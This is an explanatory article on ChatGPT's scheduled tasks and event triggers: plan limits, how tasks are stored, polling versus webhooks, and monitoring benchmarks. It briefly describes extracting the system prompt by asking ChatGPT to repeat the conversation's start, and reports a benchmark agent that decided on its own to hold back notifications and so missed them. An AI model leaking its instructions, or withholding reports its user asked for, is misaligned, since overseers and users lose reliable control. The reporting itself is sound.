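# Scheduled tasks and app triggers in ChatGPT: the August 2026 expansion

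## What scheduled tasks are and what changed in August 2026

A scheduled task is an instruction that a user stores in ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, to run later without the user present, either once or repeatedly. A simple task sends a reminder on a birthday or a news summary every morning. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI expanded the feature in three ways, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). People with free accounts could create tasks for the first time, with up to three active at once. Plus and Pro subscribers could have a task start when something happened in another service: a new email in Gmail, a new message in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, or activity on a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Users could also share a task so that someone else could adapt its instructions and schedule their own copy.

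Free access and sharing bring an existing feature to more people. App triggers change how a task works, because a task that waits for an event no longer has to check for it repeatedly.

### How the pieces fit together

OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the example request "Let me know when my package is delivered." The request doesn't mention a time or email. In the example, ChatGPT creates a task titled "Package Delivery Watch" that checks the user's Gmail every hour for delivered packages. The user can then close the app, and ChatGPT notifies them by email or on their device when it finds that the package has been delivered.

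OpenAI calls this a monitoring task. It checks for a change and notifies the user only when it finds a relevant one. It is still a clock task because time starts it, as with a birthday reminder. Checking a source at intervals for changes is called polling. In the parcel example, an hourly task runs 24 times a day, finds nothing on most days, and may still report the courier's email almost an hour late.

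An event-triggered task instead relies on a webhook, a message that one service sends to another's web address when an event occurs. The arrival of the courier's email would start the task, so it need not run on days without such an email. But this works only if the outside service sends a webhook and ChatGPT can receive it. A user who wants to follow airfares still needs a monitoring task, because polling works on any web page that ChatGPT can read.

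In the parcel example, ChatGPT also needs permission to read the user's Gmail mailbox. This makes Gmail a connected app, an outside service that the user has authorised ChatGPT to read or act in. (OpenAI called these links connectors in its 2025 notes.) A plugin is a package that can add connected apps to ChatGPT, together with reusable instructions for working with them. OpenAI warns on the help page that installing a plugin or connecting an app does not create an event-triggered task, and that the user still has to describe the event and the action.

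ChatGPT now has three parts. Chat is the question-and-answer assistant. Work is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step jobs with limited supervision, and it produces output such as documents and spreadsheets. Codex is for software development. Time-based tasks can run in Chat, but event-triggered tasks run only in Work. Codex has its own scheduling feature, which OpenAI calls automations and keeps separate from scheduled tasks.

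OpenAI has released almost every step of this feature to some plans before others, so the plan names matter. Individuals choose between Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Go is a cheap subscription that OpenAI introduced in India in August 2025 at ₹399 a month and later extended to dozens of other countries. Like Free, it does not include event-triggered tasks, so reports that "paid" users have them slightly overstate their availability. Companies buy Business or Enterprise, and schools and universities buy Edu. In Enterprise and Edu, an organisation's administrators decide which features its members can use.

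### The 2025 beta and Pulse

Scheduled tasks began on 14 January 2025 as a beta for Plus, Pro and Team (since renamed Business) subscribers. The beta covered one-time reminders and recurring actions. OpenAI wrote at the time that the feature would "eventually" reach anyone with a ChatGPT account, which it did a little over nineteen months later.

In the meantime OpenAI tried an approach that didn't require the user to write an instruction. On 25 September 2025 it released Pulse, a daily personalised briefing, as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argued that a chatbot which waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for" and leaves the next step to the user. Each night ChatGPT used the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback to work out what might be relevant, then researched it. In the morning it delivered the results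 as illustrated cards. One card from the launch post suggested that a user who had been planning holidays around a school calendar should time them to the release of train tickets. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, both of which were off by default. A card lasted one day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

Users could influence what Pulse showed them by rating cards with a thumbs up or down, or by tapping "curate" and requesting a topic. *ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, promised an attempt to include a topic the next morning if users requested it before 10 pm local time. OpenAI tested Pulse with college students before launch and reported that many began to find it useful once they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This was an early hint that people preferred giving ongoing instructions to having ChatGPT choose topics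 for them.

OpenAI planned to extend Pulse to Plus subscribers and then to everyone, but never offered it outside the Pro plan. It brought Pulse to the web for Pro subscribers on 29 October 2025. On 17 December, it added scheduled tasks to Pulse, so that subscribers could create, review and edit all their tasks on the same screen as their briefing.

### The Scheduled page and the end of Pulse

Six months later OpenAI reversed the arrangement and made the briefing part of tasks. On 17 June 2026 it added a Scheduled page to ChatGPT's sidebar, where users could see their active tasks and when each would next run, and pause, edit or delete them. Users could now choose a flexible window, such as morning or evening, instead of an exact time. Monitoring tasks could search the web and check connected apps. OpenAI said all tasks were faster and more reliable but gave no measurements.

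In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would shut down Pulse in 14 days, on about 1 July. It explained that it had learned proactive features help most when they are personalised, geared to action and "steerable by the user". It had also seen strong engagement with tasks once they appeared inside Pulse, and took this as a sign that people value a dedicated place for this kind of work.

The first lesson fits what the students had reported nine months earlier. The second is harder to assess because OpenAI published no figures and only Pro subscribers, an unusual group of users, had Pulse. People may also have used tasks more just because they could now find them. In Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), published seventeen months after the beta began, the reporter admitted to never having thought of asking ChatGPT to do something in the future. Either explanation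 would justify a page in the sidebar, but neither shows that people disliked the briefing.

The briefing survived, but users now have to request it. OpenAI suggested that former Pulse users ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails, which would produce a morning digest of their interests and practical matters such as bills, travel and appointments. Elad (2026), in *ChatGPT Can Now Automate Tasks and Send Smart Alerts*, saw the change as a move away from "passive information feeds" towards tools that users fully control. This understates how much users could steer Pulse, but scheduled briefings do give them more control, because they can read the written instruction behind a briefing, reword it or switch it off. Since August, free accounts have been able to schedule a recurring task once a day, so this kind of daily briefing is available on lower-tier plans than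 Pulse ever was.

Accounts of the June launch differ on whether it included Go subscribers. OpenAI's release note lists Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* and Tarre's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (2026) list the same four plans. But OpenAI's own post on X that day also named Go. Engadget reproduced the post but left Go out of its own text.

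Go was very probably included. A day after the launch, Elad listed the number of active tasks allowed on each plan, including Go. The August release note also suggests this, because it lists task creation as new for Free users but not for Go subscribers, which would be strange if Go subscribers had also lacked it. Most likely, the June release note was incomplete and news outlets copied its list.

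### ChatGPT Work and the first mention of triggers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that runs event-triggered tasks, on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presented it as an agent that gathers material from a user's apps and files, breaks a project into smaller steps and can work on it for hours. It ran on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same day, and used technology from Codex. Users could follow its progress, redirect it and approve important actions. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) attributed the launch to intensifying competition to sell AI tools for professional use.

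Work expanded the scope of scheduled tasks. The June release had centred on reminders, briefings and alerts, which end in a message to the user. The July examples included a task that refreshes a meeting agenda each week from new Slack updates and one that revises a presentation when feedback arrives by email. These tasks change documents, and a mistake in a document can spread further than a bad summary would.

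On the web and on mobile, Work became available first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, then to Plus and Business users over the following days. Free and Go users could get it only in the desktop app, which included Chat, Work and Codex on every plan. The later rule on triggers also treats the desktop app differently from web and mobile. According to OpenAI's help page, users create event-triggered tasks on the web or in the mobile apps, and as of November 2026 the desktop app could only display them.

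Event-triggered tasks may not have been new in August. OpenAI's release note for 9 July already describes tasks that "repeat on a schedule or trigger", and OpenAI's July launch post describes them repeating "when an event occurs". Read literally, these descriptions mean that event-triggered tasks were available seven weeks before the August announcement.

That reading is probably wrong. The launch post does include an example in which feedback arriving by email prompts ChatGPT to update a presentation, and another in which new messages from Microsoft Teams and Slack are turned into updated documents. But neither July text lists the events that ChatGPT supported or explains how to set up a task that responds to one. Teams was not among the three services that OpenAI supported in August, and a clock task that checked for new messages every hour could have done either job. In the August note,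 OpenAI introduces webhooks by name, lists the supported events and tells users to add @ChatGPT to each Slack channel they want to follow. Most likely, OpenAI described the general idea in July, perhaps before the feature was finished, and released webhooks on 25 August. Some accounts may have had them earlier, since OpenAI often releases features in stages.

### Who got triggers on 25 August

Reports also differ on which plans got event-triggered tasks in the August launch. OpenAI's main release note lists Plus and Pro. Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* adds Business and Enterprise, with access "starting today".

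OpenAI's separate notes for large organisations, the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), account for most of the gap. An entry for the same day extends event-triggered tasks to Enterprise, Edu and ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for medical organisations. The permission was off by default, so members could create these tasks only after an administrator had turned it on. Engadget was therefore right that the launch included Enterprise, but an Enterprise employee who looked for the feature that afternoon may well not have found it.

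Engadget is the only source for the claim that Business customers had triggers at launch on 25 August. The claim is plausible, but neither set of release notes lists Business for that date. By November, OpenAI's help page included Business among the eligible plans, so only the exact starting date is in doubt.

OpenAI has since taken unattended work further. On 29 September 2026, it announced that supported plugins could start automations from events in their connected apps. The same day, it introduced dots, always-on agents that pursue a goal between conversations, for eligible Pro and Business Premium subscribers. A month later, dots began texting some Pro users in the United States with updates that might be relevant to them. Pulse had offered similar updates a year earlier.

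## How tasks run on a schedule and watch for changes

A daily news briefing on a free account is about the simplest task that runs on a schedule. The user types a request, and ChatGPT stores it as an instruction with a schedule, runs it while the user is away, and sends a message at the end. OpenAI documents the parts of this process that the user sees. Most public knowledge of how it works internally comes from outsiders who persuaded ChatGPT to reveal it, so that information is older and less certain.

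### From a typed request to a stored task

The user types a request such as "Every morning, give me five world news stories and five technology stories, with links" in a chat or on the Scheduled page. ChatGPT creates the task and confirms it in the conversation. In Android Authority's June 2026 trial, *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, the confirmation was a small tile with the task's name, its frequency and a switch to pause it.

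A daily briefing fits the once-a-day limit on free accounts, but it runs within a flexible window because setting an exact time, such as 7 am, requires a paid plan.

The best public description of what ChatGPT stores for a task dates from the day after the beta launched. In *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI tools, published the instructions that ChatGPT gave him when he asked it to repeat the start of their conversation word for word. They describe a tool named "automations", which needs a title, a prompt and a schedule. The title should be short and start with a verb. The prompt should restate the request as if the user were sending it, without mentioning timing. The schedule uses iCalendar, a standard format for exchanging calendar events.

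Under those rules, ChatGPT would store the briefing roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Summarise the morning news |
| Prompt | Search for today's five most important world news stories and five most important technology stories. Summarise each one and include links. |
| Schedule | `RRULE:FREQ=DAILY;BYHOUR=9;BYMINUTE=0;BYSECOND=0` |

The schedule line, which appears in Willison's copy for "every morning", sets the task to run daily at 9:00. For a request such as "in 15 minutes", ChatGPT passes on the length of the delay, and ordinary software calculates the time.

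The instruction and the schedule are separate, so the user can change one without changing the other. Android Authority's reviewer asked for a stock price every day at 4 pm, then replied in the same chat to move it to 5 pm, and the tile updated. The separation probably also keeps ChatGPT from misreading the prompt at run time. If the stored prompt still began with "every morning", ChatGPT might take it as a request to create another task.

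Willison's text is an observation and may contain errors, because a model can make mistakes when it repeats its own instructions. But later OpenAI documentation supports the outline. As of October 2026, a shared copy of a task contains its title, instructions, schedule and original time zone.

The exact encoding may well have changed. Willison's *Codex Tool Reference* (2026) lists 232 tools from one of his ChatGPT Work sessions on 31 August, five of them in a category for automations. The 2025 instructions mentioned only one automation tool. A free user's briefing runs in Chat, which may have a different set of tools from Work. How ChatGPT stores a flexible window is also unknown, since OpenAI added those windows after Willison's first look.

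The 2025 instructions told ChatGPT to make a best guess if the user didn't give a time. Early users found that it could also get times wrong. *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day*, an undated Tom's Guide article that appears to concern the first version of the feature, describes a coffee-break reminder that arrived by email at 3 am, twelve hours off. It also reports late runs, and recommends giving precise times because ChatGPT could misread phrases such as "in 5 minutes". Checking the confirmation is the easiest way to catch a wrong time before the first run.

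### The run and the notification

At the scheduled time, ChatGPT runs the stored prompt on OpenAI's servers. For the briefing, it searches the web, chooses and summarises the stories, and posts the result in the task's conversation.

Android Authority's reviewer, who had a paid account, set up almost the same briefing for 7 am on weekdays, with two paragraphs per story. The first briefing was ready the next morning in the requested format, with no articles from the week before. Later briefings arrived in the same conversation, so the reviewer could scroll up to earlier ones. The reviewer's main complaint was that ChatGPT decides which news matters unless the prompt is very specific. Readers can check each summary against the linked article, but the links don't show which stories ChatGPT left out.

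Notifications depend on separate settings. Users can choose push notifications, email or both. A browser needs permission to show notifications, and for phone alerts OpenAI tells users to create a task in the mobile app and grant permission there. A task can therefore run correctly without the user noticing, which Sood (2026) warned about in *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* when OpenAI relaunched the feature in June. Users who miss a briefing can still read it in the conversation, but a reminder is useless if they don't see it in time.

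Keeping every run in one conversation lets ChatGPT build on earlier results. The Android Authority reviewer also scheduled a French lesson for Monday mornings and did the exercises in the chat. The next lesson focused on what the reviewer had struggled with the week before.

The drawback is that the conversation keeps growing. A daily task that returns ten stories at two paragraphs each adds 600 paragraphs in a 30-day month. The reviewer warned that ChatGPT can lose track of the original instructions in a long conversation, especially if the user also chats there. Language models are known to have this weakness, but a trial of about a week was too short to show how much it affects tasks. OpenAI has not published how much of the conversation each new run uses.

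### How a monitoring task decides what to report

At the end of each run of a monitoring task, ChatGPT decides whether to notify the user. In the first version of the feature, this was handled with a few words in the stored prompt. According to Willison's copy of the instructions, ChatGPT was to add something like "...and notify me if so" and choose a sensible frequency, usually weekly. The instructions included nothing about comparing one run with the previous one.

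OpenAI now says that monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs and stop when they meet a defined end condition. It has not explained how either works.

Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* (2025) describes one design for the same job. It introduced SentinelStep, a component that helps an AI agent wait for something by reducing the monitoring task to "every [polling interval] do [actions] until [condition]". For the parcel in the previous section, the agent would search Gmail every hour for messages from the courier until one confirms delivery. SentinelStep saves the agent's state after the first check and starts every later check from that saved state. This stops the history from growing, a problem that long ChatGPT conversations may have. SentinelStep also picks its own polling interval and adjusts it as it goes, whereas ChatGPT's tasks follow a set schedule.

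Some conditions are easy to check, such as whether a courier's email confirms delivery. But in many monitoring tasks, users ask for "important" news or "relevant" updates, so ChatGPT has to judge what they would care about.

Android Authority's reviewer tested this by asking ChatGPT to watch a software project on GitHub for critical security updates. ChatGPT sent no alerts for several days. On the fifth day, the developers released a major security patch, and ChatGPT sent an alert that described the vulnerabilities and summarised the installation steps. When the reviewer asked about the earlier lack of alerts, ChatGPT answered that the project had received only minor patches.

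This looks like good judgement, but the evidence is thin. Elsewhere in the article, the reviewer says the silence was because the developers hadn't released any new code. The two explanations can't both be right, and the reviewer doesn't mention checking the project's history. ChatGPT's account of its own past decisions is also weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. The alert on day five is more convincing.

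In a later trial, described in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, the reviewer used a task that ran when new emails arrived, but ChatGPT still had to decide what to report. He asked to hear about any email that required him to do something or came from a family member. He got three alerts in an afternoon, including one about a message from his bank that turned out not to need a response. Afterwards he found two other emails that he might have wanted to see sooner, though neither was urgent.

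### A price watch with a false alarm and a missed change

A price watch can also go wrong in several ways, though it seems to involve less judgement. Suppose a pair of headphones costs £300 and the user writes, "Tell me when the price drops by 10%." ChatGPT has to retain the £300 price from the first check to calculate the £270 target.

In *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues call this a relative condition. Their example is a share that is "up 10%". An agent can check an absolute condition, such as a share price above $300, from the current page alone.

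Now suppose the shop lowers the price a little each day:

| Daily check | Price | Change since previous check | Change since first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £300 | – | – |
| Tuesday | £285 | −5.0% | −5.0% |
| Wednesday | £271 | −4.9% | −9.7% |
| Thursday | £257 | −5.2% | −14.3% |

If ChatGPT compares each price with Monday's, it notifies the user on Thursday. If it compares each price only with the previous day's, it never finds a 10% drop and doesn't notify them. Asking for an alert "below £270" avoids the problem.

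ChatGPT could send a false alarm if it misreads the page. On Tuesday, the shop might also list a refurbished pair at £255. If ChatGPT mistakes this for the price of a new pair, it sends an alert and the user wastes a minute looking. The mistake is worse if the user has told the task to stop once the price falls below £270, because ChatGPT then stops watching on Tuesday and never alerts the user to the real drop on Thursday. Letting the task run until a fixed date is safer, though it may send several alerts about the same price.

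Timing can also cause a missed change. If the shop cuts the price to £250 for 40 minutes, and the sale could start at any moment, the chance that a check falls within it is the length of the sale divided by the time between checks. That is 40/60, or about 67%, with hourly checks, and 40/1,440, or about 3%, with the daily checks of a free account. Better wording can't prevent this kind of miss, because ChatGPT never sees the sale price. Both schedules will catch a permanent price cut, but the user hears about it half an hour late on average with hourly checks and twelve hours late with daily ones.

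Wording does matter for changes that the user hasn't thought of. *BlindToChange* (2026) found that AI agents often fail to look for changes in the world that affect a request but aren't mentioned in it, even when a web search would turn them up. For example, a price watch might report a bargain without mentioning that the manufacturer has just released a better model at the same price. A user who wants to hear about new models should ask for that, and should also specify the exact product, the seller, the condition and whether the price includes delivery.

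### Pauses and missing features

When a monitoring task is silent, normally nothing relevant has changed, but the task may instead have stopped. OpenAI says a task may pause if it is inactive, if it needs the user to do something (such as approve an action), or if the user archives or deletes its chat.

OpenAI hasn't said how long a task can be inactive before it pauses. Android Authority's reviewer worried about tasks pausing during a holiday. Monitoring tasks seem especially at risk of pausing, because a user who gets no alerts has little reason to open ChatGPT and check whether the task is still running.

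Each task's chat sits among the user's other chats, so someone tidying up old conversations may pause a task by accident. Deleting a task, however, leaves its chat in place. Users can find and resume paused tasks on the Scheduled page. For an important task, checking that page occasionally is the only reliable way to tell whether the task has nothing to report or isn't running.

Users can group chats and files into projects. Unlike a chat in a project, a task created there can't read the project's files or any files the user has uploaded. For example, someone who keeps a budget spreadsheet in a project can ask about it in a chat there but can't schedule a weekly summary of it. If the task needs only a few facts from a file, the user can write them into the instruction.

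Scheduled tasks don't support voice chats or GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. The voice restriction seems to cover spoken conversations but not dictation, since Android Authority's reviewer set up a task with a voice prompt. The lack of GPTs is more of a nuisance, because a user who has refined one for a particular job has to write the instructions again for the task.

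When someone connects a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, ChatGPT may create a "Weekly finances update" task on its own. People who already used Finances may get a one-time notification when the task appears. Users can pause or delete the task on the Scheduled page without turning off other notifications.

This departs from how the feature began. The 2025 instructions told ChatGPT to "lean toward NOT suggesting tasks" unless it was sure a reminder would help, and OpenAI gave user control as one of its reasons for replacing Pulse. A weekly summary is reasonable to offer someone who has just connected a bank account, but it concerns sensitive information, and the user has to opt out.

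### What reviewers and experiments have found

Nobody has published figures on how often ChatGPT's scheduled tasks run on time, how often its monitoring tasks raise false alarms, or how many changes they miss. The available evidence comes from reviewers' trials and from experiments on other AI agents that do similar work.

Reviews are mostly favourable. For TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature*, published the week of the June relaunch, the reviewer set up three tasks over two days. One reminded him to practise the saxophone and linked to songs he could learn. Another suggested a game about dinosaurs shortly before his child came home from daycare. The third was an 8 am local briefing on the weather, election results and the effect of World Cup matches on traffic. He concluded that the tasks saved him a little mental effort but not much time. All three worked,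 but none watched for changes, and two days is too short for a task to pause or lose track of its instructions.

Monitoring is harder to test because the event usually happens only once. For example, when a GitHub project reaches 10,000 stars (a kind of bookmark), nobody can repeat the event to see whether a different agent would have caught it. Microsoft Research, which gives this example, therefore built imitation websites where its researchers could control when events happened.

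Initial tests published in October 2025 compared an agent with and without SentinelStep. The agent did well either way when the wait was a minute or less. When the wait was an hour, it succeeded 5.6% of the time without SentinelStep and 33.3% with it. At two hours, the rates were 5.6% and 38.9%. These percentages would fit one, six and seven successes out of 18, so the test may have been small.

The full benchmark, *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), followed in June 2026. It gave agents 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. In 20 of the tasks, the event the agent was watching for never happened, and the agent passed only if it was still watching at the end.

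The researchers compared two ways of waiting. With "sleep", the agent chose how long to wait and then looked at the page again. With "wait_for", a simple program compared the text of the page every second with an earlier copy, and asked the AI model about a change only when it found a new one. The strongest model in the test was GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-5.6. It produced these results:

| Test with GPT-5.4 | sleep | wait_for |
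|---|---|---|
| All tasks, up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Tasks in which the event never happens | 70% | 95% |
| Tasks that need only watching | 76% | 92% |
| Tasks that also need action, such as opening messages | 60% | 50% |
| All tasks, up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task, up to 40 minutes | $4.65 | $0.48 |

In tasks where nothing happened, GPT-5.4 with "sleep" sometimes gave up and reported that it had not found the message it was waiting for, as if the user had asked for a single check. This should be less of a problem in ChatGPT, where a schedule starts each check and the model doesn't have to decide to keep waiting. ChatGPT would stop early only if it wrongly concluded that the task had met its end condition.

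Maldaner and colleagues mention ChatGPT's scheduled tasks and argue that a fixed schedule amounts to slow polling when events can happen at any time. They also argue that their benchmark could measure the delay, but they did not run that test. A ten-minute scenario would end before the second hourly check, so a tester would have to stretch each scenario over hours or days, which the benchmark allows. The test would still leave out cases like the 40-minute sale in the price watch, because most of the benchmark's conditions stay true once they become true.

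A newer experiment comes closer to how ChatGPT's tasks work. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed real news, market prices and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards on a simulated clock. Eight AI models each worked on eight tasks lasting two weeks to two months. In one set-up, which the researchers call cron after a common scheduling program, a fixed schedule started the agent, which did its work and stopped until the next run. This closely resembles a clock task, except that the agent could also add wake-ups of its own.

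The easiest task, much like the morning briefing, was to deliver a daily digest of ten popular Reddit posts from the day before, for 30 days. On a fixed schedule, seven of the eight models scored 99.9% or 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 96%. When Haiku had to decide when to wake up, its score fell to 42%. In one run it worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. An outside schedule prevents that kind of failure. But the score depended on whether posts had enough comments, so it is weak evidence of whether a news summary is accurate or well chosen.

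An hourly price check gave more mixed results. The agent had to report the prices of three assets every hour for two weeks, to within 0.05% of the typical price across several exchanges, some of which had outages. On a fixed schedule, five models scored above 96%, but the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 37%. The same model scored 99.8% when it could write a short program to fetch and report the prices. It may therefore be better for an AI model to write a program for routine checks than to repeat every step itself.

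All the models struggled to judge from the news whether something had been settled, such as an election or a corporate dispute. Each agent followed 60 questions for 45 days and could declare each one settled only once. The best score was 20 out of 100, and the best on a fixed schedule was 17. A correct answer earned about 61% of the credit if it came a day late and about 14% if it came a day early, so a score of 20 doesn't mean the agent was right one time in five. It is still a poor score, and many people will want to give ChatGPT this sort of task, such as telling them when a strike is over.

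Agents on a fixed schedule also didn't always report what they found. In one run, an agent decided on its own to wait for more comments before notifying the user, and so missed notifications. ChatGPT could make the same mistake because it also decides when a result deserves an alert.

Jin and colleagues also found that results varied a lot between repeated runs. Among the five strongest models on each task, differences between runs of the same model and set-up explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or waiting method. One reviewer's good results from a week with ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work for other people.

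The researchers used their own software and left out GPT-5.6 Sol, a more powerful model, because cheaper ones could already use up the $20 budget for a single run. Their scores therefore can't be read as estimates for ChatGPT itself, but their cost figures are still informative. With the cheapest GPT-5.6 model on a fixed schedule, the daily digest cost $0.39 for 30 days, or a little over a cent a day. The hourly price check cost $6.96 for two weeks, or about 50 cents a day. Tarre suggested in June that OpenAI's limits balance demand against the cost of running tasks in the background. A cost difference this large would explain why free accounts get daily tasks but not hourly ones.

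## What each plan allows

A free account can keep three scheduled tasks active at once, while Pro and Enterprise accounts can keep 15. OpenAI lists these limits on its help page, and they were the same in October and November 2026. The last column of the table shows how many times clock tasks could run in a day if a user filled every slot and ran each task as often as possible.

| Plan | Active tasks | Shortest interval | Timing | Event triggers | Most clock runs a day |
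|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 3 | Daily | Flexible windows only | No | 3 |
| Go | 3 | Probably hourly | Probably exact or flexible | No | 72 if hourly |
| Plus | 5 | Hourly | Exact or flexible | Yes | 120 |
| Business | 10 | Hourly | Exact or flexible | Yes | 240 |
| Edu | 10 | Probably hourly | Probably exact or flexible | If an administrator allows them | 240 if hourly |
| Pro | 15 | Hourly | Exact or flexible | Yes | 360 |
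| Enterprise | 15 | Hourly | Exact or flexible | If an administrator allows them | 360 |

OpenAI says hourly schedules and exact times require an "eligible paid plan" but doesn't say which plans are eligible. Its June release note covers Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, so there is some doubt about Go and Edu. Go subscribers can probably schedule hourly runs, because OpenAI applies the once-a-day rule only to Free users, both in its August release note and on the help page. A Go subscriber can check by asking for an hourly task and looking at the schedule in the confirmation.

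Go has the same three task slots as a free account and no triggers, so it offers little to someone who mainly wants more tasks. According to *OpenAI*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, Go costs $8 a month in the United States and Plus costs $20. A standard Business seat costs $20 to $25 and comes with twice as many task slots as Plus. Pro has three versions, priced at $100, $200 and $500, but OpenAI gives a single limit of 15 tasks for all of them.

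During the 2025 beta, every user with access, including Plus subscribers, could have ten active tasks, according to the technology site Dataconomy. By the June 2026 relaunch, the limit had fallen to five on Plus and was three on Go, CMOtech reported. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, a Plus subscriber asks for at least ten tasks and calls Pro "a large price jump" for someone who only wants more tasks.

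### How many times tasks can run

The limit applies to tasks that are active at the same time, so it doesn't restrict how many a user creates over time. A slot opens when a one-time task finishes or the user pauses or deletes a task. For example, a free user could set three reminders for Monday morning, then three more for the afternoon once the first three have gone off. The table's maximum of three runs a day therefore applies only to recurring tasks.

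Users can also combine several jobs in one task. A morning briefing on the news, the weather and upcoming bills takes up one slot.

On plans that allow hourly runs, clock tasks can run up to 24 times a day per slot. A user's event-triggered tasks share a separate limit of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. Since 30 × 24 = 720, a user would reach the daily limit only by reaching the hourly limit in every hour of the day.

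OpenAI lists the same limit on event-triggered runs for every eligible plan. A Plus subscriber with one event-triggered task and four hourly tasks could in theory have 816 runs a day, 720 from the event-triggered task and 96 from the hourly ones. A Pro subscriber with one event-triggered task and 14 hourly tasks could have 1,056. Pro therefore has three times as many task slots as Plus but allows only about 30% more runs. These figures assume that an event-triggered task takes up an ordinary slot, which seems likely, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

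### Usage limits may come first

Few people will get near these totals, because OpenAI also limits how much each user can use its models. OpenAI warns on its help page that a completed task in Chat can use some of a plan's allowance even if it doesn't post an update. The October version of the page doesn't include this warning. In the newer version, OpenAI advises users to pause tasks they no longer need or to run tasks less often.

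Event-triggered tasks run in Work, which has its own limits. On 25 August, the day OpenAI launched triggers, it also restored five-hour usage limits on Work and Codex for Plus subscribers, but not for Pro subscribers. It had removed those limits after releasing GPT-5.6. According to *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, said restoring them would help the company manage its computing resources.

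The five-hour limit could restrict triggered runs much more than the cap of 720 a day. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026) cites an estimate that a Plus subscriber using Astra, OpenAI's most capable line of models, may get as few as five messages every five hours in Work or Codex. If each triggered run used as much of the allowance as one message, the subscriber would get about 24 runs a day, a thirtieth of the official cap.

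That is a pessimistic case, because five messages is the low end of the estimate and summarising an email should take far less work than the demanding jobs people often give Astra. A lighter model would also make the allowance last longer. OpenAI hasn't published how much of the allowance a typical triggered run uses, so a subscriber with a busy inbox should start with a narrow filter and watch what remains.

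On 29 October, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 versions of Pro. Subscribers to these plans can therefore run more demanding tasks than before, but not more tasks at once.

In November OpenAI began testing a single usage allowance for Chat and Work with a small group of Pro subscribers. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reported that the change would reach Plus, Pro and Business in December. Conversations that use Instant, ChatGPT's fastest setting, don't count towards the shared allowance. If scheduled checks in Chat do count, they will leave less of it for event-triggered tasks. OpenAI expects only a small share of its heaviest users to reach their limits sooner.

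Free accounts have had unlimited text chats since August, subject to safeguards against abuse. But OpenAI can limit their data analysis, uploads and image creation separately, so a task that creates a picture every morning might fail because the account has reached its image limit.

### How many people use ChatGPT and its tasks

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published after its developer conference on 29 September. The company had reported more than 900 million in February, and CTV News reported its announcement of more than a billion active users on 31 July. The number of people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI itself says people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

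More than 100 million of these users, or about one in twelve, pay for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports this figure from an OpenAI press briefing on 2 December. It is about twice the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February, but the February figure left out business subscriptions. Adding the nine million paying business users that Sacra gives for that month brings the total to 59 million, so growth was closer to 70%.

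OpenAI hasn't published how many people use scheduled tasks. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the closest figure, more than 35 million weekly users of Work and Codex at the time of the conference. Since event-triggered tasks run only in Work, this is a rough upper limit on how many people used them in September, about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The actual number is probably much smaller, because many of the 35 million use Codex to write software or start each job in Work themselves. The figure can't be used to set a limit for clock tasks, because those can run in Chat.

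### Why free access is so limited

OpenAI doesn't explain the free limits in its release notes or on its help page. Sottiaux's comment about computing resources is the closest it has come to an explanation, but he was talking about Plus subscribers. Other explanations are inference, though some fit the details better than others.

Computing cost could explain the once-a-day rule. In *ReLiveGym*, an hourly price check cost about 50 cents a day, but model prices have fallen since that experiment. According to Sacra, GPT-5.6 Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and $6 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users now get in Chat, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

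If the experiment ran on Luna at its launch price, and the newer model used the same number of tokens, an hourly check would now cost about 5 cents a day. Three hourly checks would cost about $54 a year, and three daily checks would cost a little over $2 a year.

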